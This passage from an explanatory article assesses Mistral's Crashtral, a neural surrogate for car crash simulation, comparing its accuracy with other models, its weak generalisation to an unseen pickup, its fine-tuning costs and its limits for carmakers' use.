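| CarCrashNet, full vehicles | 825 | 3 |
| Shift-Crash | 5,000 | 1 |
| Crashtral | 55,049 | 10 |

Luminary also promises a model that can apply what it learns about crashes in one vehicle to another, but training on a single car gives no evidence of this. Mistral's data could be used to test the claim.

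Generating Crashtral's data took 12 million core-hours, or about 218 per crash, compared with about 61,000 for the airflow around one DrivAerML car. At the price Emmi's researchers estimated for those airflow runs, the whole crash dataset would have cost about $400,000. Emmi could have paid that from its seed round, so the cost of solver runs alone doesn't explain why it needed a larger owner. The cost was low partly because the meshes were small, with 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes, far fewer than a carmaker's production mesh.

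### Results on one pickup

Mistral first trained and tested the design on a single pickup, in three sizes. These are the errors in the predicted displacement, next to those of SMART, the strongest of the competing designs:

| Size | Weights in Crashtral | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29 million | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm |
| Medium | 358 million | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm |
| Large | 1.5 billion | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm |

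The smallest Crashtral was more accurate than the largest SMART, so design mattered more than size on this task. Making Crashtral about 50 times larger reduced its error by only 9%.

The difference was much greater for the angles at which the metal bends. Crashtral's error was 0.71°, compared with 2.83° for SMART and 0.92° for CrashSolver, the model that Elrefaie and colleagues built for CarCrashNet. SMART put the nodes in nearly the right places but got the folds wrong, which matters because a car's front end absorbs energy by folding.

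To judge the risk to the people inside, engineers also need to know how quickly the vehicle slows. One common measure is the occupant load criterion (OLC). It imagines an occupant who moves forward freely for 65 mm before the belt and airbag slow them evenly over the next 235 mm, and gives the deceleration they would feel. Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, lists the errors on 873 pickup crashes:

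| Measure | Crashtral | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Change in velocity | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Peak deceleration over 5 milliseconds | 5.65% | 7.37% |

Crashtral's error for peak deceleration is eight times its error for the OLC, probably because ripples in the predicted motion distort short peaks the most. Even so, the result is encouraging, because earlier crash surrogates predicted peak deceleration poorly.

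Razzaq reports an average OLC error of 0.56 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and an R² of 0.96 on another set of 128 held-out crashes. That R² means the typical error is about a fifth of the spread among the crashes. An engineer could use the model to separate clearly better designs from worse ones, but not to rank two designs whose OLCs differ by half a g.

Mistral ran all these comparisons itself and may have tuned its own design more carefully than the others. In *CarBench*, differences in training changed the order of the leading aerodynamics models. Crashtral's 15% to 17% lead over SMART in displacement is larger than most of the gaps in that paper, but nobody outside Mistral has published a check of it.

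### One model against eight specialists

The more important experiment compared a general model trained on all eight vehicles with eight specialists, each trained on one. Both sides had the same compute budget. If that budget covers all eight specialists together, only about an eighth of the general model's training went to each vehicle, so it could outperform the specialists only if training on the other seven vehicles helped.

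O'Shei reports that the general model with 1.5 billion weights beat the specialists. Razzaq says the result depends on scale, so a smaller general model evidently has less of an advantage, or none. This is probably because it has to fit eight vehicles into the same number of weights that a specialist can use for one. Size therefore seems to matter more for learning many vehicles than it did for the single pickup.

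This supports Mistral's hypothesis that one model can learn crash physics from many vehicles and improves with size. Mistral compares the trend to the scaling laws of language models, whose errors fall predictably as the models and their training data grow. Three model sizes and eight vehicles are little evidence for such a law, especially since the gain from size on one vehicle was small.

### A pickup outside the training data

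The specialist comparison tested vehicles that the general model had been trained on. On a pickup outside its training data, the displacement error was 106.2 mm, about 15 times the error on the pickup in the single-vehicle test. Crashtral therefore doesn't generalise well enough for a carmaker's engineer to load a new vehicle design and trust the answer.

Part of that error may come from timing. A truck moving at 56.3 km/h covers 106 mm in about 7 milliseconds, so an error in the predicted deceleration could misplace even the parts that hardly deform. An average over the whole structure can't separate this from errors in the predicted crumpling. Either way, an error of 10 cm is far too large for judging whether the driver's footwell stays intact.

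Even after fine-tuning on 100 simulations, the error was 16.9 mm, more than twice the error on the pickup Mistral had studied in detail. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Crashtral, which was pre-trained on many vehicles, needed 44 simulations to adapt to a new truck. The best single-vehicle model needed 108, about 2.5 times as many, to reach the same accuracy.

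The much larger factor of 18 that Mistral advertises comes from a different task, adapting to a finer mesh. On meshes ten times finer than those in pre-training, Crashtral reached an error of about 3% with 18 times fewer simulations than a model trained from scratch. This could be very useful, since solver runs take the most computing on fine meshes. But Faisal doesn't say what the 3% is relative to. On CarCrashNet's Silverado, the error was either 3% or 17% depending only on that choice.

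### What a carmaker could do with it

A carmaker would have to run its solver a small number of times on each new vehicle before using Crashtral. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a surrogate built from 500 solver runs broke even after about 520 designs. With 100 initial runs, it would break even after about 120. A company that simulates thousands of crashes a week, as BMW does, could complete 100 runs within a day.

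After that, the model could compare many more thicknesses and shapes than the solver can. Predicting one moment of a crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes takes 9 seconds on an Nvidia H200 GPU, so a crash lasting a tenth of a second, with a prediction every 5 milliseconds, would take about three minutes. That is slower than "in seconds" suggests for a production mesh, but still much faster than a solver run of up to 24 hours. An ordinary engineering department could also fine-tune the model, since one H200 can train the medium-sized version on a mesh of 30 million nodes.

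Brandstetter's estimate of the time saved is too high, at least by his own figures. Dotson reports that he put crash simulation at roughly 30% of the time between a car's first design and production, and said development could shrink from three years to two. Thirty percent of three years is less than eleven months, so to save a full year, Crashtral would have to eliminate all the time spent on crash simulation and some spent on other work. Engineers would still run the solver on the best designs and crash real prototypes, so a saving of a few months seems more plausible. It could be larger if earlier answers prevented expensive redesigns.

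Accuracy on a carmaker's own data is the bigger uncertainty. Crashtral was trained on simulations from the solver OpenRadioss, which overstated the peak force by almost 15% in the Yaris comparison, and a carmaker may use a different solver with different errors. Fine-tuning on the carmaker's results should bring the model closer to that solver, but the public tests don't show how many simulations this takes. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, is testing the model on its own crash data. Tata Consultancy Services is assessing it for industrial use, and Tata Motors is considering a collaboration. None of the three companies has published results.

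### One wall at one speed

Crashtral takes the impact speed as an input, but every crash in its data happened at the same speed, so it has had no opportunity to learn what a change in speed does. The energy that the structure must absorb is

E = ½mv²,

where m is the vehicle's mass and v its speed. At 40 mph instead of 35, the energy is 31% higher. Metal that held at the lower speed may buckle at the higher one, and a network can't infer that reliably from crashes at 35 mph alone.

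The flat wall is another limitation because it loads the whole front of the vehicle at once. When the fronts of two colliding cars only partly overlap, one side takes most of the force and the vehicle may rotate. The general model has not been trained on the sequence of folds this produces. Its data also contain no side or rear impacts, though Mistral plans to cover both in later versions.

Side impacts could be harder to predict accurately enough to be useful. Only a door and a pillar separate the passenger from the other vehicle, so an error of 17 mm matters more there than at the front of a pickup. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) studies side impacts with a pole, using a full-vehicle model from the carmaker SEAT. SEAT keeps the model and the simulations confidential, so Mistral could not simply add them to its public data.

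O'Shei raises a similar doubt about materials, asking whether the predictions will hold for unusual crumple zones and new composites. Fibre composites tend to crack and splinter where steel would fold, and plastic strain, which Crashtral predicts, describes metal better than a splintering panel. A carmaker using such parts would need to test the model on them separately, even if the rest of the vehicle resembled one in the training data.

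### Other fields and the release of the weights

Crashtral is the first of a planned family of physics models, and Brandstetter cautioned at the launch that one model may not serve many fields of engineering. A model that works well for crashes may be unsuitable for aircraft or computer chips. He was more cautious than in May, when he claimed that Emmi's approaches carry over between industries with "minimal structural intervention". Armadillo supports his caution because it uses tokens for parts and welds, which have no counterpart in the air around a car. The team may still be able to reuse what it learned about representing shapes, preparing data and checking predictions.

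Mistral plans to release Crashtral's weights in January 2027 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Carmakers could then run it on their own computers without sending unreleased designs to Mistral. Outside researchers could repeat the pickup test on vehicles that Mistral didn't choose and find out how often roughly 100 simulations are enough. The planned benchmarks with Nvidia could make such tests easier to compare. But Nvidia supplied the computing infrastructure for training Crashtral, so a good result on them would be less independent than one from a carmaker or a university.
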